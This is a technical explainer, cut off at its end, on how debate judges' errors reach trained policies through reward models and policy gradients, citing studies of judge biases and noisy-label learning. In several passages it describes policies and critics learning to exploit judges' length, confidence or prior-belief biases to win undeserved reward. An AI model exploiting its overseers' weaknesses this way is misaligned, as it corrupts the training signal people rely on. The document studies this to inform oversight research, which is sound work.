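# How debate judge errors propagate through reward models into trained policies

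## How debate verdicts become training rewards

Debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems on questions the supervisor could not settle alone. Two models argue before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and the judge decides which of them won. This verdict can serve as a reward, in which case training makes the behaviour that won more likely. Judges get some debates wrong, and a wrong verdict affects training as strongly as a right one. Whether these errors average out over thousands of debates or become habits in the model depends on the kind of error and on how the verdict reaches the model.

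### From question to verdict

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) to address a gap in how people teach machines. People can teach some tasks by demonstrating them. They can teach others, such as a robot's backflip, by recognising when the task is done well, even if they cannot perform it themselves. Neither approach works when an answer's flaw is too subtle for the person to spot.

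Irving and colleagues propose a zero-sum game between two agents. Both see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements, and a human reads the exchange and picks the winner. In their example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which the judge would pick at this point because it sounds warmer. Alice replies that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which would switch the judge's choice to Alaska, but Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The hope is that strong opponents will bring up whatever the judge would have missed, until neither has anything left to say that would change the judge's mind. This depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie in such a game, a claim that Irving and colleagues call empirical.

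More recent work often gives the two sides different roles. A proposer answers the question, a critic responds to the answer, and the judge decides whether to accept it. Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5. The proposer counts 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5 and answers 53. The right answer is 47, because six numbers are on both lists. The critic points out that 15 is one of them. The judge may not know how to do the count, but can check that 15 is divisible by both 3 and 5, and rejects the answer. If the critic misses the overlap, or the judge dismisses the objection, the proposer is rewarded for answering 53.

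In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues ran this kind of debate on competition mathematics at Google DeepMind. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the reward.) Their judge, a smaller model that they never updated, read the problem, the proposer's solution and the critique. They sampled its decision eight times and rewarded each side with its share of the votes, so six votes for the proposer gave the proposer 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

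Training on debate verdicts can remove the need to hold a debate for every question. Irving and colleagues noted that once training is over, the debate can stop after the opening answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton take the same approach in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post that accompanies the paper of that name. They keep only the proposer's first response, because they want a model that answers well by itself. Their practical reason for using a model as judge is that no program can score writing quality or open-ended research, and a person cannot quickly read a task attempt that runs to millions of tokens. They expect developers to use current models to judge the training of the next generation, which would make the weak judge a normal part of AI development. A bad verdict has a more lasting effect in training than in a one-off debate, because it shifts the model that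 will give all later answers instead of spoiling a single one.

### Three training arrangements

In the original proposal, the verdict rewards the debaters. The policy, meaning the model that training changes, is the model doing the arguing, and it usually plays both sides. Kenton and colleagues used one set of weights for proposer and critic. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the debaters predict how people would judge each point, and human raters judge only where the judge's procedure requires it, which keeps the number of human judgments bounded.

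Error enters this arrangement at the verdict, either because the judge reasons badly about a good debate or because the critic never found the flaw, which can mislead even a judge who reasons well. Because the rewards sum to a constant, accepting a wrong answer rewards the proposer, and rejecting a right one rewards the critic by the same amount. Training therefore pushes both roles towards exploiting the judge's weaknesses.

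The verdict can instead reward a separate policy, which writes an answer for other models to argue over and is the only model that learns from the outcome. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, study debate as a way to produce reward labels for a stronger model's answers. Their critic is allowed to agree with the proposer. They measured the labels on programming and logic problems but did not train any model on them, and they caution that better labels do not guarantee better policies. Both the judge's errors and the critic's enter the reward. In the pairings where debate helped, the judge was about as accurate as the critic (within three points on their measure), which suggests that it was largely adopting the critic's opinion, mistakes included. If the critic stays fixed while the policy trains, the policy may also come to make errors that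 the critic was never good at finding.

In the longest route from verdict to reward, developers collect verdicts, fit a reward model to predict them, and train the policy on its predictions. Irving and colleagues suggested this because human time is expensive. People would judge some of the debates, and a learned predictor would judge most of them. They expected the predictor to need less data than the debaters because they assumed that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. They proposed to check the predictor by showing the same debate to it and to a human.

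When a reward model is trained on debate verdicts, wrong verdicts become wrong training labels. The reward model adds its own errors because it generalises from a limited number of verdicts, and it makes more when the policy starts producing outputs unlike any in the collected data. These errors also depend heavily on whether the reward model sees the whole debate, as Irving and colleagues had in mind, or only the answer. A reward model that sees only the answer has to predict the verdict without the critic's help, so it benefits from what the critic pointed out only to the extent that the labels taught it to detect the same things.

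### Reward models, and what optimizing against them involves

A reward model is typically a language model with a small added network that turns a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ into a single score, $r(x,y)$. When each verdict compares two outputs, the standard way to fit the scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the probability of winning depend on the difference between them:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(r(x,y_2)-r(x,y_1)\big)}$$

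Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring output a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Fitting means choosing the scores that make the observed verdicts most probable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this is logistic regression on score differences. Predictions depend only on these differences, so adding the same constant to every score for a question has no effect. If the judge accepts or rejects one output at a time, ordinary logistic regression applies, with $P(\text{accept}) = 1/(1+\exp(-r(x,y)))$.

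The formula allows for judge error by giving the weaker output some chance of winning, but it assumes that this chance approaches zero as the gap in quality grows. Christiano, Leike and colleagues doubted this in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), where people compared short video clips of an agent's behaviour. The researchers assumed a 10% chance that the person answered at random, however obvious the comparison. This caps predicted probabilities at 95% and limits how far one clearly wrong verdict can shift the scores.

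Neither version can separate good reasons for a verdict from bad ones. If the judge picks the longer of two equally correct answers 60% of the time, and length is the only difference between them, the best-fitting reward model scores the longer answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The model then describes the judge accurately, but it also rewards length. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a related mismatch between fitting the reward model to compare behaviours and using it to train an agent, which may lead to a worse policy than the quality of the fit would suggest.

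In reinforcement learning against a reward model, the policy produces several outputs for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring outputs more probable and the lower-scoring ones less so. Arrangements without a reward model use the same loop, with the verdict in place of the score. Best-of-n selection avoids the compute of training by leaving the policy's weights unchanged. It draws n outputs, scores them all, and keeps the top one. Selection pressure is zero at n = 1 and grows with n. Both methods favour the highest-scoring output, even when it scores highest by mistake.

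Developers commonly add a KL penalty to limit how far the policy travels. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the policy's probabilities over outputs have moved from those of the starting policy $\pi_0$. The policy $\pi$ then maximises

$$\text{average reward} - \beta \cdot D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where a larger $\beta$ makes each step away more expensive. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) puts the same idea as a budget, with a cap on the divergence and free optimization underneath it. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of output on which the reward model was fitted, where its predictions are more trustworthy. It corrects none of the reward model's errors. In the experiments of Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which used a second, "gold" reward model as the standard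 of truth, the penalty raised the score that the policy could reach at a given divergence but brought no measurable improvement in the gold score.

### Kinds of judge error

The true reward is the reward an error-free judge would give. A verdict departs from it when the judge accepts an incorrect output (a false positive) or rejects a correct one (a false negative). Elasky and colleagues consider false positives more harmful for training because they teach the policy that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas false negatives only withhold reward from good answers. When the judge must choose between a correct answer and an incorrect one, each mistake is both a false positive and a false negative.

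Youden's J is the true positive rate (the share of correct outputs that the judge accepts) minus the false positive rate (the share of incorrect outputs that the judge accepts). A judge who accepts 85 of 100 correct answers and 30 of 100 incorrect ones has a J of 0.55. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) use J to analyse training on noisy rewards in *Rate or Fate?*, where J is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information, and below 0 for one who accepts wrong answers more readily than right ones. With accept-or-reject verdicts, J is also the gap between the average rewards of correct and incorrect outputs, so it measures how strongly the reward favours correctness. Accuracy can hide this, because if 90% of the answers are correct, a judge who accepts everything is 90% accurate but has a J of 0.

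The rates leave out the pattern of the errors. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, who study automatic checkers of arithmetic answers, call an error random if, once it is settled whether the output is correct, the error has nothing to do with the question or the output. The debate version is a careless misreading. Now and then the judge mixes up who said what, and does so as often for good answers as for bad ones, whatever the subject. No behaviour of the policy makes the slip more likely, so over many debates it favours no particular way of answering. (Real carelessness probably gets worse with long transcripts, and to that extent it stops being random.)

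A systematic error depends on some property of the question, the output or the debate, so it recurs whenever that property does. For instance, a judge who favours longer speeches accepts the answer 53 in the counting example more often when it comes with three fluent paragraphs than when it stands alone. Egashira and colleagues point out that the rates of such errors can change during training, since the policy may learn to trigger or avoid them. A value of J measured before training may therefore soon become inaccurate.

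A policy can exploit a judge's systematic false positive if it can learn to produce the property that triggers the error. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) adds that the policy must produce that property often enough for training to reinforce it. The preference for long speeches easily meets both conditions. Some answers are longer than others by chance, the longer ones win more often, and the next version of the policy writes longer answers. A judge who favours the last speaker is just as biased, but no debater can learn to go last if the rules fix the speaking order. Irving and colleagues worried about a subtler case, in which the judge already believes something false. A policy can learn to open with that belief, and the critic may then have no argument that persuades the judge. Critics can also exploit judges. When Kenton and colleagues tried debates without a word limit,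 the critiques grew long and won on almost all prompts. These wins are false negatives, in which a bad critique persuades the judge to reject a good answer.

A small experiment in the 2018 paper shows how debate changes the pattern of a judge's errors. Irving and colleagues trained a judge to recognise handwritten digits from six random pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time. They then had an honest player and a liar, both search procedures rather than trained models, take turns choosing the pixels. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images. The judge's mistakes on random pixels had been scattered across the digits, but the lies that still worked clustered on 8 and 9. A 5 could pass for an 8, and a 4 for a 9. The likely cause was a rule that let players reveal only nonzero pixels, which kept the honest player from pointing to the gap where an 8 would have had ink.

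Judges are likely to err more on hard questions. These errors are not random, because they depend on the question, but the policy cannot seek them out, because it does not choose its questions. Gupta and Joshi report an extreme case from one automatic verifier, which rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines false positives of this kind, where the tests for particular programming tasks let wrong solutions through. Judging the same question again does not help much, because the errors recur.

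A high average can also hide judge errors. Suppose half the answers are correct at every level of difficulty. On the easy 80% of questions, the judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones, so J is 0.85. On the hard 20%, it accepts 40% of correct answers and 60% of incorrect ones, so J is −0.2. The overall J is still 0.64, even though the reward favours wrong answers on the hard questions.

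## What errors debate judges make

Researchers measure a judge's errors by giving it a fixed set of debates about questions with known answers and counting the wrong verdicts. No model learns from those verdicts, so the counts describe the judge before any policy has adapted to it. Elasky and colleagues report the most detailed recent counts for the proposer–critic format.

### Which errors a critic removes

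Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge from the same model family. Three pairings worked on 976 competitive programming problems, and two worked on the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where a solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. The judges were only somewhat weaker than the debaters at programming itself. Qwen3.5-122B, for example, solved 74% of the problems alone, while its judge solved 65%. On the puzzles the gap could be very wide, as when Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. For comparison, each judge also evaluated the proposer's defense of its answer without a critic, a procedure known as consultancy.

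The judges were scored by macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for correct answers and one for incorrect answers. Each F1 score combines the share of answers in that class that the judge identified with how often the judge was right when it chose that class. A judge therefore gains little by always giving the same verdict. If 60.8% of answers are correct, a judge that accepts every answer has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of 0.378.

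On code, debate raised macro-F1 over consultancy by 14.0 points for the larger Qwen pairing, 14.0 for Gemini, and 15.7 for Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as judge. The changes for the other two pairings were +1.4 and −0.2, neither distinguishable from zero. With a simpler judge prompt, the larger Qwen pairing's gain fell to 7.3 points because the consultancy judge improved while the debate judge stayed about the same.

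Where debate helped, it did so mostly by reducing how often judges accepted wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues report that the false positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points on these three pairings, while the false negative rate stayed roughly flat. The false positive figures probably understate the change, because they seem to be shares of all verdicts rather than of incorrect answers. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a post about the same experiments, gives enough detail to check this for the larger Qwen pairing on code. Accuracy rose by 7.6 points, and balanced accuracy (the average of the judge's accuracy on correct and incorrect answers) rose by 14.3. Since 73.7% of the proposer's answers were correct, these figures imply that the judge accepted correct answers about as often as before and incorrect ones about 28 points less often. Youden's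 J, the difference between those two acceptance rates, therefore rose by almost 0.29.

When a judge's verdicts are used as rewards, reducing false positives can help much more than reducing false negatives. Suppose a policy gets 10 of 100 hard questions right, and the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones. The judge then rewards 9 correct answers and 36 incorrect ones, so only a fifth of the rewarded answers are correct. Lowering the false positive rate by 28 points, to 12%, raises that share to 45%, while removing every false negative instead raises it to only 22%. False positives make up most of the rewarded answers on questions the policy usually gets wrong, which are the ones where it has the most to learn.

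Consultancy may be too easy a baseline, though. A developer who didn't use debate would more likely show the judge only the answer than let the proposer argue for it unopposed. The post includes that comparison and adds three pairings on mathematics. The figures below are macro-F1 scores.

| Task | Debater and judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
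| Puzzles | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

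Debate beats the bare answer by 15 to 19 points on the puzzles and, for the larger Qwen pairing, on code. Debate helps less in mathematics. One-sided advocacy made every judge worse there, and Elasky and colleagues found from the transcripts that it induced false agreement. Much of debate's apparent gain in mathematics comes from undoing that damage. The gpt-oss judge did as well with no arguments as with debate, and the smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, did better with no arguments.

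A commenter on the post raised a different worry, that macro-F1 favours judges who split their verdicts evenly. Consultancy pushes judges towards acceptance, so debate could score higher even if the judges were guessing under both procedures. Elasky and colleagues replied by calculating the macro-F1 of random verdicts at the acceptance rates they had observed for the larger Qwen pairing on code. Random verdicts scored 0.498 for debate and 0.487 for consultancy, so the judge's leaning towards acceptance accounts for about one point of the 14-point gap.

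### Errors that pass from critic to judge

On the two code pairings where debate made no difference, the critics were no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also checked less when there was a critic. Elasky and colleagues reviewed samples of correct verdicts for signs that the judge had worked through the problem itself. They found such signs in 67–82% of gpt-oss-20B's sampled verdicts without a critic, depending on the format, and in 16–31% with one. For Qwen3-4B, the share fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. Both judges tended to summarise the critic's objection as if it were testimony.

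Stronger judges kept checking, but they still often appeared to adopt the critic's opinion, despite instructions to verify the solution themselves. In one of the pairings where debate helped, with Qwen3.5-35B as judge, Elasky and colleagues reported that the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of that gap would exist even if the judge never deferred to the critic, because critics are wrong more often on hard questions.

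The critics mostly erred by wrongly agreeing with the proposer and seldom by inventing objections, so the errors that reached the judge were largely false positives. Further argument did not correct these errors. In the pairings where debate helped, removing all rebuttals after the critic's opening left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged.

### Earlier measurements, with a hidden text

The older evidence comes largely from reading comprehension tasks where the debaters can read a story and the judge cannot. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this set-up, mainly with human debaters, and found no benefit when language models debated. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found a benefit. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued for opposing answers, one of them correct, to questions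 about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens. The judge saw only the question, the two answers and the arguments, in which a tool marked every quotation that matched the story.

Human judges picked the correct answer in 88% of debates, compared with 78% under consultancy and 60% with no arguments. The corresponding figures for model judges were 76%, 54% and 48%. When the debaters could argue but not quote, the model judge became less accurate, because the side with the wrong answer could lie more easily.

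*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) then tested weak judges on mathematics, coding, logic and multimodal questions. Elasky and colleagues describe debate's benefit in that study as weak or absent when the judge could see all the information. Part of the earlier advantage may therefore have come from debaters showing the judge passages it couldn't otherwise read. That would not explain the 2026 gains on code and puzzles, where the judge could see the whole problem and answer.

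Khan and colleagues also investigated why their human judges made mistakes. In the final test, 21 people gave 953 verdicts, of which 161 were wrong (12% of debate verdicts and 22% of consultancy verdicts). For each wrong verdict, the researchers read the transcript, the judge's explanation and the relevant part of the story, then labelled every cause that contributed. The shares below are for debates and add up to more than 100% because a verdict can have several causes.

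| Cause | Share of wrong debate verdicts |
|---|---|
| The correct side chose poor quotations | 67% |
| The correct side did not respond adequately to its opponent | 26% |
| Quotations could not easily demonstrate the correct answer | 26% |
| The judge misread the debate or missed key evidence | 25% |
| The correct answer required large inferences beyond the text | 14% |
| The debate was hard to follow | 9% |
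| The judge relied on a wrong intuition or prior belief | 5% |
| The correct side ignored a question from the judge | 5% |
| The judge chose the wrong answer by accident | 4% |
| The judge made an invalid leap of logic | 2% |

The overall error rates imply only about 60 wrong debate verdicts, so each cause at 5% or below accounts for one to three cases. It is still clear enough that in most wrong verdicts, the side with the correct answer had argued poorly, and a more careful judge reading the same transcript would not necessarily have done better. In 74% of wrong consultancy verdicts, by contrast, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer.

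### Random slips and recurring biases

Only some of these causes resemble random error. Choosing the wrong answer by accident does. Inattention is partly random, since anyone can misread a line, but a long or confusing debate makes it more likely. Poor quotations are less random than they look, because the same debater may keep overlooking the same kind of evidence, and some answers are hard to support with quotations no matter who argues for them.

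Sampling adds further random error to model judges, so the same judge can reach different verdicts on the same transcript. A majority vote over repeated samples removes much of this noise but not the judge's stable errors, which gives a rough way to separate the two. When Khan and colleagues tried this with GPT-4-Turbo, voting raised accuracy by 4 points but removed only 19% of the errors, and three votes were enough to get the full benefit. By the same logic, the eight samples per debate that Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used in their 2026 training runs would reduce noise in the reward without correcting the judge's consistent errors.

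Voting helped much more when the votes came from different people. Combining up to six human verdicts per question, weighted by each judge's stated confidence, raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. This suggests that people's errors overlapped less than the errors in one model's repeated verdicts, though the comparison isn't clean. Khan and colleagues leave open whether the pooling cancelled mistakes by judges or by debaters.

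The stable errors of model judges include several biases that the same experiments exposed.

- **Length.** When Khan and colleagues told debaters to write arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words, the longer arguments won more often before a GPT-4-Turbo judge. The researchers had first noticed the problem when they couldn't tell whether a new method produced better arguments or merely longer ones. They imposed strict word limits in response.
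- **Order.** Some verdicts changed when the two answers swapped places. GPT-3.5-Turbo was the worst affected. The researchers judged every debate in both orders to offset this.
- **Confidence.** Model judges were overconfident, while human judges were underconfident. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict after a swap of positions and remained more than 98% confident both times. This matters most where the reward is the judge's stated probability, since a confident mistake then pays almost as much as a correct answer.
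- **Unverified quotations.** The judge had instructions to trust only the quotations that the tool had verified, and it sometimes believed the others anyway.

Prior belief is another of these biases, and it contributed to a few of the human judges' wrong verdicts. A debater can exploit some of the biases by writing more or inventing a quotation, but cannot exploit the order of the answers if the organisers randomise it.

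### Errors that different judges share

If one model keeps making the same mistakes, a developer might replace it with a panel of different models. The panel helps less if its models err on the same questions. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding by Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, that nine frontier judges carry about two effective votes.

Kohli did not use debates. Nine models from seven families, among them GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority label of 100 human annotators served as the right answer. Kohli then measured how strongly the errors of each two judges correlated, and converted the average correlation $\bar\phi$ into a number of effectively independent votes:

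$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

Nine judges count as nine independent votes if they are uncorrelated, and as one if they are perfectly correlated. The measured average correlation was 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding judges with the same average correlation could not raise this figure above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

Kohli tested nine judges on 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, no real improvement on the best single judge's 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of that gap, even when Kohli gave those methods the correct answers.

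Some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which human annotators disagreed. However, the level of human disagreement explained only 7% of the gap, or 14% when items were grouped more finely. The result also held when judges chose the better of two responses, a task closer to a reward model's. There, the nine judges amounted to 2.0 independent votes. Nobody has yet reported the same calculation for debate judges. A critic might make their errors more independent by showing them evidence they would all have missed, or less independent by misleading them all in the same way.

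When all nine judges agreed in Kohli's main experiment, they were still wrong 9% of the time. If a panel supplied the reward in training, the policy would be trained on those errors as if they were certain to be correct, so unanimity would be weaker protection than it appears.

### How errors change with the model that writes the answers

Gupta and Joshi point out that nearly all published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs, whereas a judge used in training faces a policy whose outputs keep changing. A fixed set cannot show how the judge's errors change once a policy trains against it. The nearest substitute is to test the same judge on answers from different models.

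*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models, each of which solved problems and checked the solutions of all the others. The checker saw one solution and no critique, then reasoned about the solution before declaring it correct or incorrect. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B. Gupta and Joshi cite this fall in the true negative rate as evidence that a judge's errors drift. At a true negative rate of 17%, the checker's J cannot exceed 0.17, even if it accepts every correct solution.

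The weaker model's mistakes were often easy to see, such as self-contradictions. The stronger model tended to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason from it consistently, so its solution read well throughout. Shared family traits could also have contributed in this example, since a Qwen model was checking another Qwen model. They can't be the whole explanation, because Zhou and colleagues found the same trend for nearly all their checkers, in mathematics, factual knowledge and verbal reasoning.

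False negatives had a different cause. Checkers often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, but on hard problems their own solution was often wrong. In an analysis of the hard problems, such mistakes accounted for 39.1% of false negatives. Checkers became slightly better at recognising correct solutions as the solver improved. So if a policy changes during training much as a strong model differs from a weak one, the errors of a judge working alone would shift from rejecting good answers towards accepting bad ones.

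Having an opponent may reverse the effect of persuasiveness on judge accuracy. Khan and colleagues created debaters of varying strength from four language models, partly by generating up to 32 versions of each argument and keeping the one that a preference model rated most persuasive. More persuasive models made the judge less accurate in consultancy, where one model argues unopposed, but more accurate in debate, because persuasiveness helped the side with the correct answer more than the other side. GPT-4-Turbo was both the preference model and the main judge, so this selection already favored, to some degree, arguments that exploited the judge's weaknesses. Accuracy also rose with the debaters' strength when other models judged.

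But the conditions favoured debate. The judge could rely on verified quotations, earlier training had already inclined the models towards honesty, and one of the two debaters always had the correct answer to defend. A critic facing a wrong solution from a strong proposer has no such guarantee. It must first find the mistake, and Zhou and colleagues found that mistakes become harder to detect as the solver gets stronger.

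## Why random errors average out, and what that costs

A judge who gets 30% of debates wrong can, in theory, train a policy that is almost always right, as long as the errors are random. Such errors shrink the difference in reward between good and bad outputs but do not reverse it. This holds whether the developer uses the verdicts to train a reward model or to reward the policy directly. However, the developer needs more verdicts or training steps to make up for the errors, and ends up with a worse policy if the budget runs out.

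### Flipped verdicts in a reward model

Take two outputs, A and B, and let $p$ be the probability that an error-free judge prefers A. The real judge reaches the same decision but reports the opposite with probability $h$. A then wins if the judge prefers A and reports it faithfully, or prefers B and flips:

$$P(\text{A wins}) = (1-h)\,p + h\,(1-p) = h + (1-2h)\,p$$

With enough verdicts, a reward model learns this probability instead of $p$. It equals 0.5 when $p$ is 0.5 and rises linearly with $p$ if $h$ is below 0.5, so the output that the error-free judge favours still wins more than half the time. At $h = 0.3$, a pair with $p = 0.9$ comes out at 0.66, and a pair with $p = 0.6$ at 0.54. At $h = 0.5$, every pair comes out at 0.5, and at higher values of $h$ the order reverses.

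The scores do shrink. The favoured output's Bradley–Terry lead at $p = 0.9$ falls from 2.20 to 0.66. After that shrinkage, the lead cannot exceed ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, however one-sided the pair.

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, proved a general result of this kind. Their example is a customs official who learns a rule for spotting smugglers from records of past inspections, each of which independently gave the wrong result with the same probability $h$, below one half. A rule that is wrong about a fraction $d$ of travellers then disagrees with the records at a rate of $h + (1-2h)d$, the same straight line as before. The correct rule has $d = 0$ and disagrees least, so the official can choose the rule with the fewest disagreements, even though no rule fits all the records. The official doesn't need to know $h$, because the lowest disagreement rate is an estimate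 of it.

Random errors increase the number of verdicts needed to tell the correct rule from a wrong one. A rule that is wrong about a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases disagrees with the records more often than the correct rule does, by at least $\varepsilon(1-2h)$. Noise multiplies this gap by $1-2h$, and the number of observations needed to tell two frequencies apart grows with the inverse square of the gap between them. The number of verdicts needed therefore grows as $1/(1-2h)^2$.

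| Share of verdicts flipped | Gap that remains | Verdicts needed, relative to no flips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.25 times |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 times |

These multiples assume that verdicts vary somewhat even without errors, as they do on close calls. If error-free verdicts were perfectly consistent, a single contradiction would be enough to discard a wrong rule. With any noise, one contradiction would no longer be enough, so the first few errors would increase the number of verdicts needed by more than the table suggests.

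Some existing preference datasets may have error rates far down this table. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran label-checking software on five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. If those flags were all correct and the errors were random, HH-RLHF would need about 20 times as many labels as a clean dataset, and SHP about 500 times as many. Neither condition is likely to hold exactly, since the software only identifies suspicious labels, and none of these datasets contains debates. But the estimates show how quickly the number of labels needed rises as the error rate approaches one half.

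Accept-or-reject verdicts need two error rates, because a judge may accept wrong answers more often than it rejects right ones. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues) analyses this case. Its condition for learning is that the false positive and false negative rates add up to less than 1, which is the same as requiring a positive J. For a training method that corrects for the flips, the paper's error bound contains a term proportional to 1/J that falls as one over the square root of the number of labels. Keeping that term as small as it would be with error-free labels therefore takes about $1/J^2$ times as many labels. When both error rates equal $h$, J is $1-2h$, and the multiples in the table apply again.

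Unequal error rates also move the cut-off at which a fitted model accepts an answer. The judge in this example accepts 85% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. If an answer has a 40% chance of being correct, the judge accepts it with probability 0.30 + 0.55 × 0.40, or 52%. A classifier trained on the verdicts would approve that answer, although it is probably wrong, because the cut-off has moved from a 50% chance of being correct to 36%. This matters if the developer converts the scores back into accept-or-reject rewards, but not if the developer uses them only to rank answers, because the ranking is unchanged.

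### When the error rate differs between pairs

Real judges flip some verdicts more readily than others. The formula still applies to each pair with its own $h$, so the favoured output keeps its lead wherever that pair's $h$ is below one half, but the size of the lead becomes unreliable. Suppose two pairs both have $p = 0.9$, but the judge flips 5% of verdicts on the first and 40% on the second. The learned probabilities are 0.86 and 0.58, which correspond to leads of 1.8 and 0.3. A policy trained on these scores would gain almost six times as much reward from the first improvement as from the second, even though the two are equally valuable.

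An average error rate below one half is not enough to preserve the order. Angluin and Laird give a small counterexample with two kinds of case, both in the category to be learned. The rare kind makes up 10% of cases and gets the wrong label 60% of the time. The common kind makes up the other 90% and gets the wrong label 48% of the time, so 49.2% of all labels are wrong. The correct rule includes both kinds and disagrees with 49.2% of the labels. A rule that leaves out the rare kind disagrees with only 47.2%, so more data would make the learner more confident in the wrong rule.

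A reward model that cannot treat different kinds of pairs separately may learn the wrong order even if the judge's error rate is below one half for every kind. For example, the longer answer might be better in 40% of pairs, where the judge flips 10% of verdicts, and worse in the other 60%, where the judge flips 45%. A model that can only reward or penalise length will reward it, since that agrees with 63% of the verdicts, and will therefore rank 60% of pairs wrongly. A more flexible model could learn both patterns, but it could also memorise wrong labels, as Pan and colleagues warn reward models tend to do. Memorised errors never average out, because averaging requires the model to pool many verdicts on similar outputs.

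### How J determines the direction of training

When verdicts are used directly as rewards for the policy, the averaging takes place over many small updates. Rad and colleagues derive the outcome for group-normalized policy gradients, a family of training methods that includes the widely used GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The policy produces a group of outputs for the same question, and the judge gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. The algorithm computes each output's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the output's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the output more likely.

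Let $b$ be the probability that the policy's output on a given question is incorrect. The judge accepts correct outputs at rate $t$ and incorrect ones at rate $f$, so $J = t - f$. The average reward $q$ and its standard deviation $\sigma$ are

$$q = (1-b)\,t + b f = t - Jb, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

A correct output earns $t$ on average, which is $Jb$ more than $q$. An incorrect output earns $f$, which is $J(1-b)$ less. After division by $\sigma$, the average advantages are

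$$A_{\text{correct}} = \frac{Jb}{\sigma}, \qquad A_{\text{incorrect}} = -\frac{J(1-b)}{\sigma}$$

and the difference between them is $J/\sigma$. For the judge with rates of 85% and 30%, and a policy that is wrong 60% of the time, correct outputs have an average advantage of +0.66 and incorrect ones −0.44.

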